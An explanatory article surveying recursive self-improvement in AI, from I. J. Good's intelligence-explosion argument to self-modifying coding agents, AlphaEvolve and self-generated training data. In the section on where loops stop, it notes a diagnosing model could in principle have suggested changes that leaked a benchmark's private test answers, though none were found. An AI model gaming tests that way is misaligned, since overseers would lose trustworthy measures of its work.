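# Recursive self-improvement in AI: how it could work, how fast, and whether narrow systems could come first

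## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help more with the next ones. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, before any technology could carry it out. AI companies now use their own models to write code, run experiments and prepare training data for later models, so in a weak sense the process has already begun, though people still set the research agenda. Researchers dispute whether the process will eventually speed itself up without further outside help, and how far it could go if it did.

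Some of the dispute is only about words. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the loosest definition, a technology that contributes to its own improvement, fits almost every technology since the first tools, since people use hammers to make hammers. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reserve the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Every AI laboratory has recursive self-improvement under the loose definition but none does under the strict one, so the term is not very informative unless the speaker specifies how much of the work AI does.

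### Good's argument

Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. The version that everyone quotes is by Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that many writers date to 1965. It takes up three sentences. Spelled out with the help of Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, where the philosopher David Chalmers rebuilds it premise by premise, it goes like this:

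1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far outdoes every human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can. If people designed it, it can design a machine better than itself.
4. That machine is a better designer again, and the same reasoning applies to it and to each one after it.
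5. Intelligence therefore climbs from generation to generation and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good expected such a machine by 2000. He was wrong about the date, but that doesn't affect his reasoning. He also wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is true only if two things he did not state also hold. The designers' ability to find improvements must grow faster than the difficulty of finding them, and no other input can hold the designers back.

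The missing premise concerns how hard improvements are to find. Chalmers calls it the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He sees several ways it could fail. Intelligence might have a ceiling, or more intelligent systems might be no better as designers. Returns might also diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain in one generation yields 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, halving each time. The machines would then go on improving for ever but never get more than about 21 per cent above where they started.

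In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that diminishing returns are the normal case. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. His main example from computing is Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years. It held from 1971 to 2014 while the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, because the industry kept adding people and money. The example also partly supports Good, since chips kept improving as long as the effort grew fast enough. If the researchers were software, copying them might supply that growth. Thorstad's claim is about how much progress a fixed amount of effort produces, and it leaves open how fast the effort would grow if the improved machines supplied it.

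Philosophers pay less attention to the premise about other inputs. An AI system with excellent ideas about training still has to test them, which takes chips, electricity, data and time. Chalmers covers such constraints with the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of will or deliberate prevention. In a footnote, he says that limited resources might count as a defeater or might mean that the capacity was never there, and that the choice will not matter much for his purposes. Resource limits matter a great deal to a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, and Cunningham and colleagues build their models around them.

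Chalmers also drops Good's requirement that the machine beat people at everything before the process starts. He requires only some capacity, such as programming ability, for which an increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. A system well below human level overall could then in principle start the process, though Chalmers did not find it obvious that any such system is possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", called such a starting point a "seed AI". Other abilities would improve only to the extent that they correlate with the first.

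### How a model is made, and where AI can enter

Good imagined a machine that designs another machine. Today's language models are built in a series of stages, and AI can take over parts of one stage while people do all of the next.

Developers first gather text, code and images, remove what is repetitive or poor, and add material written for the purpose. A model can do the sorting and write some of the new material. In pretraining, a neural network then learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, and the training program adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, after each batch. AI can propose changes to the network's architecture or write faster kernels, the low-level programs that carry out the arithmetic on the chips. A test shows within minutes whether a kernel runs faster, whereas evaluating a new architecture may require expensive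 training runs. Kernels have less room for improvement, though. Cunningham and colleagues note that a kernel at 50 per cent efficiency can improve by a factor of two at most.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the patterns that earned a reward. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) credits much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program rather than a person checks each answer. AI can help by writing tasks, building the simulated environments in which the model practises, or grading answers that no simple program can check.

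At the evaluation stage, developers test candidate models and decide which to keep. AI can write the tests, grade the answers and look for failures. A verifier is whatever decides that an answer or a change is good, whether a test, a proof checker, a benchmark or a person. A fault in the verifier does more damage than a fault elsewhere, because the other stages are set up to produce whatever it approves.

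The finished model usually works inside a scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools that turn it into an agent able to carry out a long task. A scaffold is ordinary software, so an agent that can program can rewrite its own. AI can also help design the chips that all of this runs on, but a factory still has to make them, so this stage is much slower than the others.

Measuring any of this requires distinguishing three uses of compute. Training compute is used to train a model. Experimental compute is used to test research ideas rather than train the final model, and it is the larger of the two. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs 10 per cent. Inference compute is used to run models, including any that do research.

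Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If a new method gets a model to the same level with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. By one simple measure in Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold each year.

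They measure capability itself with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. They warn that the index is flawed, like every other measure of capability so far.

### Four claims under one name

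Because "recursive self-improvement" has so many meanings, Cunningham and colleagues build their analysis on four narrower terms.

A feedback loop exists when a system's outputs later become its inputs. For example, Salvaggio reports that, by Anthropic's own count, Claude had written 80 per cent of the company's merged code as of May 2026, and some of that code goes into making later versions of Claude. This shows that a loop exists, but not how strong it is. AI has had feedback loops for a long time, and most technologies probably have them.

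R&D automatability means that AI could make technological improvements on its own that are at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. It does not mean that AI actually does the work. For example, a laboratory's research could be automatable but still done by people because the law requires a person to design and approve each experiment.

Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers or training compute. For example, a laboratory would show it if its algorithmic efficiency doubled in twelve months, then in ten, then in eight, while its staff and chips stayed the same. If every doubling took twelve months, progress would be exponential and very fast but not accelerating in this sense, and if the doublings took longer and longer, progress would be slowing. Acceleration could begin before AI has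 replaced the last researcher, and replacing the last researcher would not guarantee it. It could also stop again if AI improved one part of the training process until another part became the limit. Cunningham and colleagues find, using a rough calibration, that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

In the strict sense, an intelligence explosion is an increase in capability that reaches infinity in finite time. The simplest example is an argument about speed, which Chalmers takes from Yudkowsky's early writing. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of its designers' work, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months,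 and so on. The intervals add up to four years, at which point speed is infinite.

Yudkowsky later gave up this argument from hardware trends, and physics rules out the infinity anyway. Chalmers replies that human thinking is probably nowhere near the physical limits, so a process that stopped at those limits would still go far beyond it. Good did not have an infinity in mind, and like him, many writers use "intelligence explosion" for any very rapid rise in capability driven by AI. A forecast of an explosion in this looser sense can come true even if the strict kind never happens.

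I. J. Good went in a single sentence from a machine that can do research to an intelligence explosion, but the first doesn't guarantee the second. Even if AI could and did do all research, progress could still slow down if each new idea took more work to find than the last.

### What the "self" is

When an agent rewrites its scaffold, the software around its model, the model's weights stay the same. The agent as a whole improves, and the change can take effect the same day. When Claude writes code for training the next Claude, the older model doesn't improve. A successor with new weights replaces it, typically months later. The self-improving system in this case is a line of models, or more concretely a company with its staff, chips and data. A model can also write training examples for a different model, perhaps a smaller one or one that belongs to another firm. This improves AI too, but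 it is recursive only if the second model goes on to help build a third.

Salvaggio, a critic of the industry's claims, thinks the word "self" is misleading because every such improvement depends on an automated substitute for human judgement that someone installed for a specific task. A test suite, for example, can show whether a program runs but not whether a research question was worth asking, and progress on tasks that can be checked this way doesn't necessarily carry over to tasks that can't. He adds that the agents in a swarm are copies with the same training, so they converge on the same ideas if left alone. As evidence, he cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which agents received research questions from unpublished papers. They managed the engineering but continued with approaches that had plainly failed when they should have started over.

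The comparison with the microphone is weaker than the experiment because it describes a sealed loop, whereas AI laboratories keep bringing in people, new data and new hardware. The definitions that Cunningham and colleagues use also don't require a self. Acceleration requires only that more capable AI, whichever system has the capability, helps people or AI find better algorithms faster. Salvaggio could therefore be right about the word "self" and the loop could still run. His objection does bear on how strong the loop is. If there are automatic checks for kernels but none for the choice of research questions, AI will speed up work on kernels, while people will still choose the questions at their own pace.

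## Search programs that improve agent code, algorithms and chips

Rewriting an agent's scaffold, or using a model to search for a faster algorithm for part of the training pipeline, doesn't change the model's weights. Such changes cost far less than training a new model, and a program can often check them, so researchers have been able to build and measure loops that make them. The idea is older than language models, though, and its first rigorous version required much more of a change than a good test score.

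### Rewriting only after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it proves that the rewrite is useful. The logician Kurt Gödel's self-referential formulas inspired the design and its name.

The machine starts with two pieces of software: a program that deals with the outside world, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, and a proof searcher, which works from a list of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the starting code (including the proof searcher itself), whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function, typically the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life. The searcher generates candidate rewrites of the code, each paired with an attempted proof that making the rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is. When a proof succeeds,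 the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too.

A Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite beats leaving its code as it is. Because the unchanged machine would go on searching and might find a better rewrite later, this proof also shows that the rewrite beats waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, relative to its axioms, its resources and its initial way of searching. In theory, the machine therefore can't get stuck with a small gain that blocks a larger one, as a system that accepts any small gain can.

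Schmidhuber's machine can make only changes that it can prove are improvements. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so some improvements stay out of reach even with unlimited computing power. A real machine also misses improvements that it cannot prove within its limits on time and memory. The time needed to search all proofs in order of length grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Schmidhuber's searcher instead tries short programs that write proofs, which reaches some long proofs much sooner.

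It is hard even to set up a theorem that a change will improve a modern AI agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gets a new tool for running tests. The tool sounds useful, but whether it helps depends on the task and on how the underlying model was trained, and a tool tuned for one setup may hinder the agent in another. A proof would need axioms that predict how the tool would affect a very large neural network's behavior, and nobody has those. Schmidhuber wrote that the limits of provability "should not worry us", because where no proof exists humans cannot do much either. But engineers routinely test changes and adopt them without proof that they help.

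### Testing in place of proof

Trying things out is what the working systems do. Their details differ, but they share one loop:

1. Keep an archive of programs with their scores. At the start it holds a single program.
2. Pick a program from the archive and show its code and past results to a language model, which proposes a change.
3. Run the changed program on a test and record its score.
4. Add it to the archive if it meets some minimum standard, and return to step 2.

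Programmers have evolved code in this way for decades. Older systems changed programs using handwritten rules, which are hard to design well. A language model is trained on a great deal of code, so a much larger share of its edits make sense. The archive matters because testing gives no guarantee like Schmidhuber's. A loop that keeps only its best program can get stuck when every small change makes that program worse. With an archive, it can go back to a mediocre program and try another direction.

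### Agents that edit their own scaffold

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) of Zhang and colleagues applies the loop to a coding agent, whose scaffold is the program in the archive. The first agent was deliberately simple, with a frozen model, a tool for running shell commands, and an editing tool that could only display or overwrite whole files. One set of experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model throughout.

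Each round begins with the choice of a parent. The chance of choosing an agent is proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of test tasks that the agent solves and n is the number of its offspring that can still edit code. An agent that solves 50 per cent and already has four working offspring gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30 per cent and has none gets 0.12, so the loop is slightly more likely to try the weaker one. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the record of a task that the parent failed and writes a single proposal for a general improvement, in the form of a feature request. The parent carries out the request on its own code.

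The new agent first takes a ten-task test of basic editing. If it passes, it takes a longer test, and the strongest agents in the SWE-bench experiment attempted 200 tasks in all. Agents that can no longer edit code are discarded because they couldn't produce new agents. The others stay in the archive even if they score below their parents.

Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix reported problems in real open-source projects. On the full set of Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The improvements were ordinary engineering. The agents gave themselves an editor that could show specific lines and replace a specific string. They also began making several attempts at a task, having a model choose the best one, and taking earlier attempts into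 account in later ones. Among the ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, those from rounds 4 and 56 scored worse than their parents, and a loop without an archive might have got stuck there.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part changed. The Polyglot scores here come from the 50 tasks they used during the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
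| No archive, always modify the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Starting agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modify the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The run in which the starting agent makes every modification shows how much recursion contributes. Agents in the archive still improve, but they never make modifications themselves, so their improvements can't lead to better modifications. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with the full system's 30, and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 24. Search with a fixed improver therefore accounts for more than half of the gain on each benchmark, and recursion accounts for the remaining 11 and 10 points.

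The 10-point gap on Polyglot amounts to five tasks out of fifty. Three repeat runs of the full DGM on that benchmark averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which suggests that the gap isn't just noise, though these repeats cover only the full system. Both versions ran for the same number of rounds, but a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while the version with a fixed improver cost about $10,000. Zhang and colleagues respond that the cheaper version had levelled off, so spending more on it might not have helped.

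The evolved agents also broke their own software less often, which is a more direct sign that they got better at modifying agents. In the full DGM, 51.3 per cent of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the starting agent made all the modifications.

Other groups have built similar systems, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes several of them. Gödel Agent replaces parts of its own code while it is running. The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how the loop chooses parents. It judges an agent by the results of its whole clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants, and not only by the agent's own score. Live-SWE-agent builds new tools for itself in the middle of a job, without a separate search.

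### AlphaEvolve

The DGM's agents work on themselves, while AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, works on whatever algorithm its user gives it. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve* that the user only has to supply a starting program, mark the blocks that may change, and write an evaluation function that gives each candidate one or more scores.

In each round, AlphaEvolve draws a parent program from its database, plus a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. Two models respond with edits to specific lines. Gemini 2.0 Flash is faster and supplies many ideas, while the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplies fewer but better ones. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, and the evaluation function scores the result. Candidates face easy tests first, so that little computing is spent on poor ones. Because the models are good, AlphaEvolve needs only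 thousands of proposals, compared with millions for its predecessor FunSearch, and can spend around 100 hours of computing on testing a single candidate.

The best-known result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method of this type, which came from Volker Strassen's 1969 work. On a set of more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent.

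The results on Google's own computers matter more for recursive self-improvement. AlphaEvolve found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity that would otherwise sit idle. It also made one version of FlashAttention, a kernel used in running language models, 32 per cent faster, and sped up a kernel that Google uses to train Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on.

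In principle, that last result completes a feedback loop, because Novikov and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve does better with stronger models. When they replaced its mix of models with a single small one, it did worse at finding matrix algorithms. A better Gemini would therefore make a better AlphaEvolve, which would make the next Gemini cheaper to train. The strength of the loop depends on how much the training cost falls.

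### One kernel and the whole training run

The kernel multiplies large matrices. These don't fit in the chip's fast memory, so the kernel cuts them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on details of the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the size. It tested each candidate rule on real chips, using half of the matrix shapes that Google's engineers had needed, and kept the other half for checking the final rule. With that rule, the kernel ran 23 per cent faster on average than with the rule that experts had written, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

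The two numbers fit together because the kernel is only a small part of training. If it takes up a fraction f of the total time, and becomes s times as fast, then the whole run gets shorter by

f × (1 − 1/s)

With s = 1.23, the bracket is about 0.19. A total saving of 1 per cent then means that f is about 0.05, so this kernel took up roughly 5 per cent of training time. The estimate is rough because the 1 per cent is rounded and the 23 per cent is an average over matrix shapes that may not all be equally common. Doubling the kernel's speed would have saved less than 3 per cent of training time, and the most that any speedup of the kernel could have saved is about 5 per cent.

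AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent saving in training time is worth a great deal of money at Google's scale, but it makes for a very weak self-improvement loop. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, which means researchers gain 1 per cent roughly every four days. AlphaEvolve would need about seventy successive savings of this size to halve the training time.

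The saving in human work may matter more than the 1 per cent, which doesn't include the time engineers can now spend on something else. Novikov and colleagues write that tuning such a kernel used to take several months of engineering and now takes days of automated experiments. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the white paper, gives the earlier time as "weeks". But Novikov and colleagues call the gains for AlphaEvolve's own development "moderate" and say that one trip around the loop takes months.

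A year later, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool at Google, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's uses. It found better rules for managing cached data in two days, where people had needed months. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That is far more than the 1 per cent for Gemini, perhaps because Google's engineers had already tuned Gemini's training heavily. These are Google DeepMind's claims about its own product, without control runs, and the review gives no new figure for Gemini's total training time.

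Outsiders can check AlphaEvolve's method, though not the claims made about it, because others have rebuilt it. *CodeEvolve* (2025), one of several open-source versions, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, and it does well with models that anyone can download. An organisation with the skill to write a good evaluation function and the computers to run it can evidently use the same method.

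### Network architectures and chip layouts

Researchers had automated parts of AI design before language models could write code. In 2017 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google published a system in which one neural network wrote descriptions of others. A program built and trained each candidate, and the candidate's accuracy served as the reward for the network that had proposed it. This method, called neural architecture search, produced competitive image classifiers but required training more than 12,000 candidates. Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar later showed that random search over the same kind of design options came close to the leading methods, so much of the credit belonged to the people who had chosen the options. The networks it found classified images and played no part in designing later networks, so the improvement wasn't recursive.

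Chip layout is the more disputed example. In 2021 a Google team led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie reported in *Nature* that a program trained by reinforcement learning could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, with layouts at least as good as those of human experts. Google used it for its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips on which it trains its models. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, then rebuilt the method and found in 2023 that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, generally did better. The Google researchers replied that the rebuilt version had skipped training on earlier chips and had used much less compute. *Nature* reviewed the paper and let it stand with an addendum in 2024. The dispute is hard to settle because outsiders cannot rerun the method on Google's chip designs. Google's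 use of the layouts shows that they were good enough to manufacture, but not that the learning method beat the alternatives.

It is also unclear how much credit AlphaEvolve deserves for its chip work. It worked on the code that describes a circuit's logic rather than on the placement of blocks. Its first contribution removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. But Novikov and colleagues say that the software that later turns such code into a physical circuit had independently found the same improvement, so the finished chip may have gained nothing. The 2025 announcement doesn't mention this. In the 2026 review, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, says that a later circuit from AlphaEvolve was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the next generation of TPUs. The review doesn't give the amount of power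 or area it saves.

### Where the loops stop

In all of these systems, people decide what counts as a good result and write a program to check for it. Novikov and colleagues call this AlphaEvolve's main limitation, since it rules out problems that can't be evaluated automatically. Even when automatic evaluation is possible, writing the evaluator can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which describes how experts worked with AlphaEvolve, reports that they spent many months discovering constraints they had left unstated and working out which scores would lead it to valid solutions. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, sees a similar limitation across the field. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, quotes him as saying that "the real gap" before autonomous systems is verification, and that people still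 choose which part of the code the AI should improve.

Evaluation is also expensive. Zhang and colleagues spent about $350 to run one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks. If all 80 new agents had taken that test, testing alone would have cost $28,000, more than the whole experiment did. The short first test reduced the cost by removing broken agents early. Longer tasks cost more to test, so a loop that tried to improve an agent at month-long projects would be slow and expensive.

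When a search picks the best of many candidates on a small test, it selects partly for luck. The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0 per cent of the 50 tasks used in the search but only 30.7 per cent of the full set, so almost a third of its apparent gain disappeared. The SWE-bench score of 50.0 per cent comes from tasks that guided the search, so it might also have been lower on a full run. The model that diagnosed failures could also see the benchmark's private tests, so it could in principle have suggested changes that gave away the answers. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and the changes and found no such changes.

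Transfer to another benchmark is better evidence that the gains are real. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score and nearly as high as the agent that evolved on Polyglot itself. The agent that evolved on Polyglot gained much less on SWE-bench, where the score rose from 20.0 to 24.5 per cent. Google tested AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule on recent workloads that the search had never used, then measured it again after installing it in its data centres.

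The frozen model is another limit, because a scaffold can bring out abilities the model has but can't add what it never learned. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into their SWE-bench agents, it solved 19.0 per cent of tasks with the starting scaffold and 59.5 per cent with the evolved one. With o3-mini, the same change raised the score only from 23.0 to 33.0 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet evidently had a lot of ability that the crude starting tools kept it from using. On Polyglot, where the agent had evolved with o3-mini, the evolved scaffold raised the scores of two Claude models by only slightly more than one point each. Zhang and colleagues say this also suggests that the improvements carry over between models, but so small a gain is weak support. Once the tools no longer hold the model back, improving the scaffold helps less, and the next large gain has to come from changing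 the weights.

Physical limits are easiest to see in AlphaEvolve's results. A kernel's running time can't fall below zero, and a scheduling rule can recover only idle capacity. Schmidhuber told Schlak that the only limits to self-improvement are the speed of light and the available computing power. That may be true of a process that can work on anything, including its own hardware, but a loop confined to one component runs out of improvements much earlier, after what may look like rapid progress.

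### Improving the method of improvement

AlphaEvolve mostly improves products. The algorithms it finds don't become part of AlphaEvolve, and its rules for storing and selecting programs stay as its designers wrote them. There are two partial exceptions. The faster kernel helps train its future models, though the effect is small, as worked out above. The models can also suggest instructions for the prompts during a run, and these instructions evolve alongside the programs. Switching off this feature made the search for matrix algorithms less effective, so it improves the process a little, although agents that run whole research projects control much more of the process.

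The DGM goes further because the agents it improves also do the improving, so an agent that gets better at editing code will also get better at editing itself. This works only where the task and the self-modification need the same skill. A better score on a poetry benchmark, for example, would be little evidence that an agent had become better at rewriting its own software. The agents also couldn't change some parts of the process, such as the rule for choosing parents and the step in which o1 analyzes a failure and chooses what to try next.

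In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed one of these restrictions by combining the agent that solves tasks and the agent that proposes modifications into a single program that can edit all of itself. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), this system and Gödel Agent can edit their own procedure for making changes, unlike earlier systems that evolved programs with language models. The hyperagents added a lasting memory and a way of tracking performance across generations, neither of which their designers had built in.

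To test whether these additions were real improvements in method, Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and used them to produce agents that grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The transferred hyperagents did this well, and nearly all of the benefit came from the part that modifies agents, not the part that solves tasks. This is the clearest evidence among these systems that a program has improved its way of improving, since knowledge specific to papers or robots would be of little use for grading mathematics.

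However, the hyperagents gained about as much on coding as the DGM had. Being able to edit the whole procedure let the method work on more kinds of tasks, but did not clearly make it faster where it already worked. The model, tasks and evaluation stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

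## Models that learn from data and tasks they generate

A better scaffold can only bring out abilities the model already has, so a self-improvement loop must change the model's weights to go further. The model can generate much of the training material itself, including new problems, answers, and grades for those answers. This method worked first, and most completely, in board games.

### Self-play in games

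In self-play, a program learns by playing against copies of itself. Arthur Samuel used the idea for draughts in the 1950s and Gerald Tesauro for backgammon in the 1990s. The best-known case is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It started with random weights and the rules of chess, shogi or Go, and saw no human games. It learned as follows:

1. A neural network takes a position and gives each move a probability, along with an estimate of who will win.
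2. A search program uses these numbers to explore several hundred continuations, then picks a move. Because the search looks ahead, its choice is usually better than the network's first guess.
3. The program plays both sides to the end of the game, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training moves the network's first guess towards the search's choice, and its estimate towards the actual result. The next search then starts from a better guess.

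In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after about four hours of training on thousands of Google's chips.

Most tasks lack the features that made self-play work in chess. The rules of chess provide a perfect verifier, which determines the result of any finished game with almost no computation. They also provide a complete simulator, in which the search can try out moves. And the opponent is always as strong as the learner, so the problems get harder at the right pace. Writing a useful research proposal has no comparable verifier, simulator or opponent. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, point out that a model inventing its own tasks would in general have to invent the environment and the reward function too. According to *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), most self-play with language models has stayed in code and mathematics,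 where automatic verifiers exist.

### Generating, checking and retraining

The basic loop for a language model is simple:

1. The model writes many answers to each question.
2. A verifier scores the answers and discards the poor ones.
3. Developers train the model on the survivors, which makes similar answers more likely.
4. The new model returns to step 1.

STaR, a method from 2022, kept the chains of reasoning that led to a known correct answer. Without an answer key, developers can ask the model to check its own work. A model may be able to recognise a right answer that it failed to write, because checking an answer can be easier than producing one. For example, filling in a sudoku grid takes much more work than confirming that no row, column or box repeats a number.

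Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 400 right. An imperfect verifier accepts 90 per cent of the right answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. It therefore keeps 360 right answers and 180 wrong ones, and 67 per cent of the survivors are correct, up from 40 per cent. In general, if the model is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts right answers at rate a and wrong ones at rate b, the share of survivors that are correct is

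pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

This is higher than p whenever a is larger than b, so even a mediocre verifier helps. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the increase, here 27 points, the generation-verification gap. If training reproduces the surviving answers faithfully, the new model will be right 67 per cent of the time.

If the verifier went on catching 70 per cent of the errors and accepting right answers at the same rate, a second round would give 86 per cent and a third 95 per cent. Suppose instead that the 180 wrong survivors all contain the same mistake, which the verifier never notices. The retrained model now makes this mistake in 333 answers out of 1,000. The verifier accepts all of them, along with 600 of the 667 right answers, so the correct share falls from 67 to 64 per cent and the loop stops helping after one round. The mistake is now almost twice as common as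 it was at the start.

In practice, these loops also stop improving models early. Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters check their own answers to school mathematics problems, and the gain from checking fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. It disappeared about as quickly in larger models as in smaller ones. Some of the first-round improvement came from the two smallest models learning to put their answers in the required format, rather than from better mathematics.

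The models' answers also became less varied. After retraining, the models were more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts but less likely to solve it within many. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers, and that retraining therefore made those answers even rarer.

On trivia questions, the gap was below one point from the start, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models could check answers well enough to gain. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8 per cent of the puzzles, and filtering its answers added 17 points. All of these models date from 2023 and 2024. With a suitable checking method, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew with pretraining compute, so newer models may gain more before they stall.

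### Models that grade themselves

Many requests have no single correct answer, so the verifier has to grade quality. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues had Llama 2 70B write several answers to each prompt and grade them against a rubric. They then trained it to prefer its highest-graded answers to its lowest. Because the same model writes and grades the answers, training can improve both skills.

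"Self-Rewarding Language Models" describes three successive models, the first of which learned only from human-written examples. In comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, the three won 9.9, 15.4 and 20.4 per cent of the time. The gains hadn't levelled off when the run ended, but the average answer had more than doubled in length. The automatic judge used in these comparisons is known to favour long answers, so the added length may explain some of the improvement.

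SPIN, a method also called self-play, has a limit that AlphaZero didn't have. It trains a model to tell its own answers from human-written ones and to produce answers more like the human ones, so the model has nothing left to learn once the two match. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) reports that over six rounds of a related method with a 4-billion-parameter model, the gains levelled off after the third.

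### Models that set their own problems

A fixed set of questions eventually becomes too easy, as a fixed chess opponent would. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model both write coding tasks and solve them. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of the three hidden. Python runs the program, which rules out tasks that don't work and settles whether an answer is correct. If the model solves a proposed task in a share r of its attempts, it earns a reward for the proposal of

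1 − r, or nothing if r is 0 or 1

A task solved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, while one that no attempt solves earns nothing. The aim is to produce tasks that are difficult but solvable.

Training on these coding tasks improved mathematics scores too, and larger models gained more. Most of the benefit came from learning to solve problems rather than learning to set better ones. In one comparison, the full method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score by 7.0 points. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded only the solving, the gain was 5.6 points. As with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the part of the loop that improves the method of improvement contributed less than the rest.

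*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does not use the Python check. It starts with two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each one several times. The Solver's most common answer counts as correct. The Challenger gets the highest reward when about half of the Solver's answers match this answer, which should indicate that the question is at the edge of the Solver's ability.

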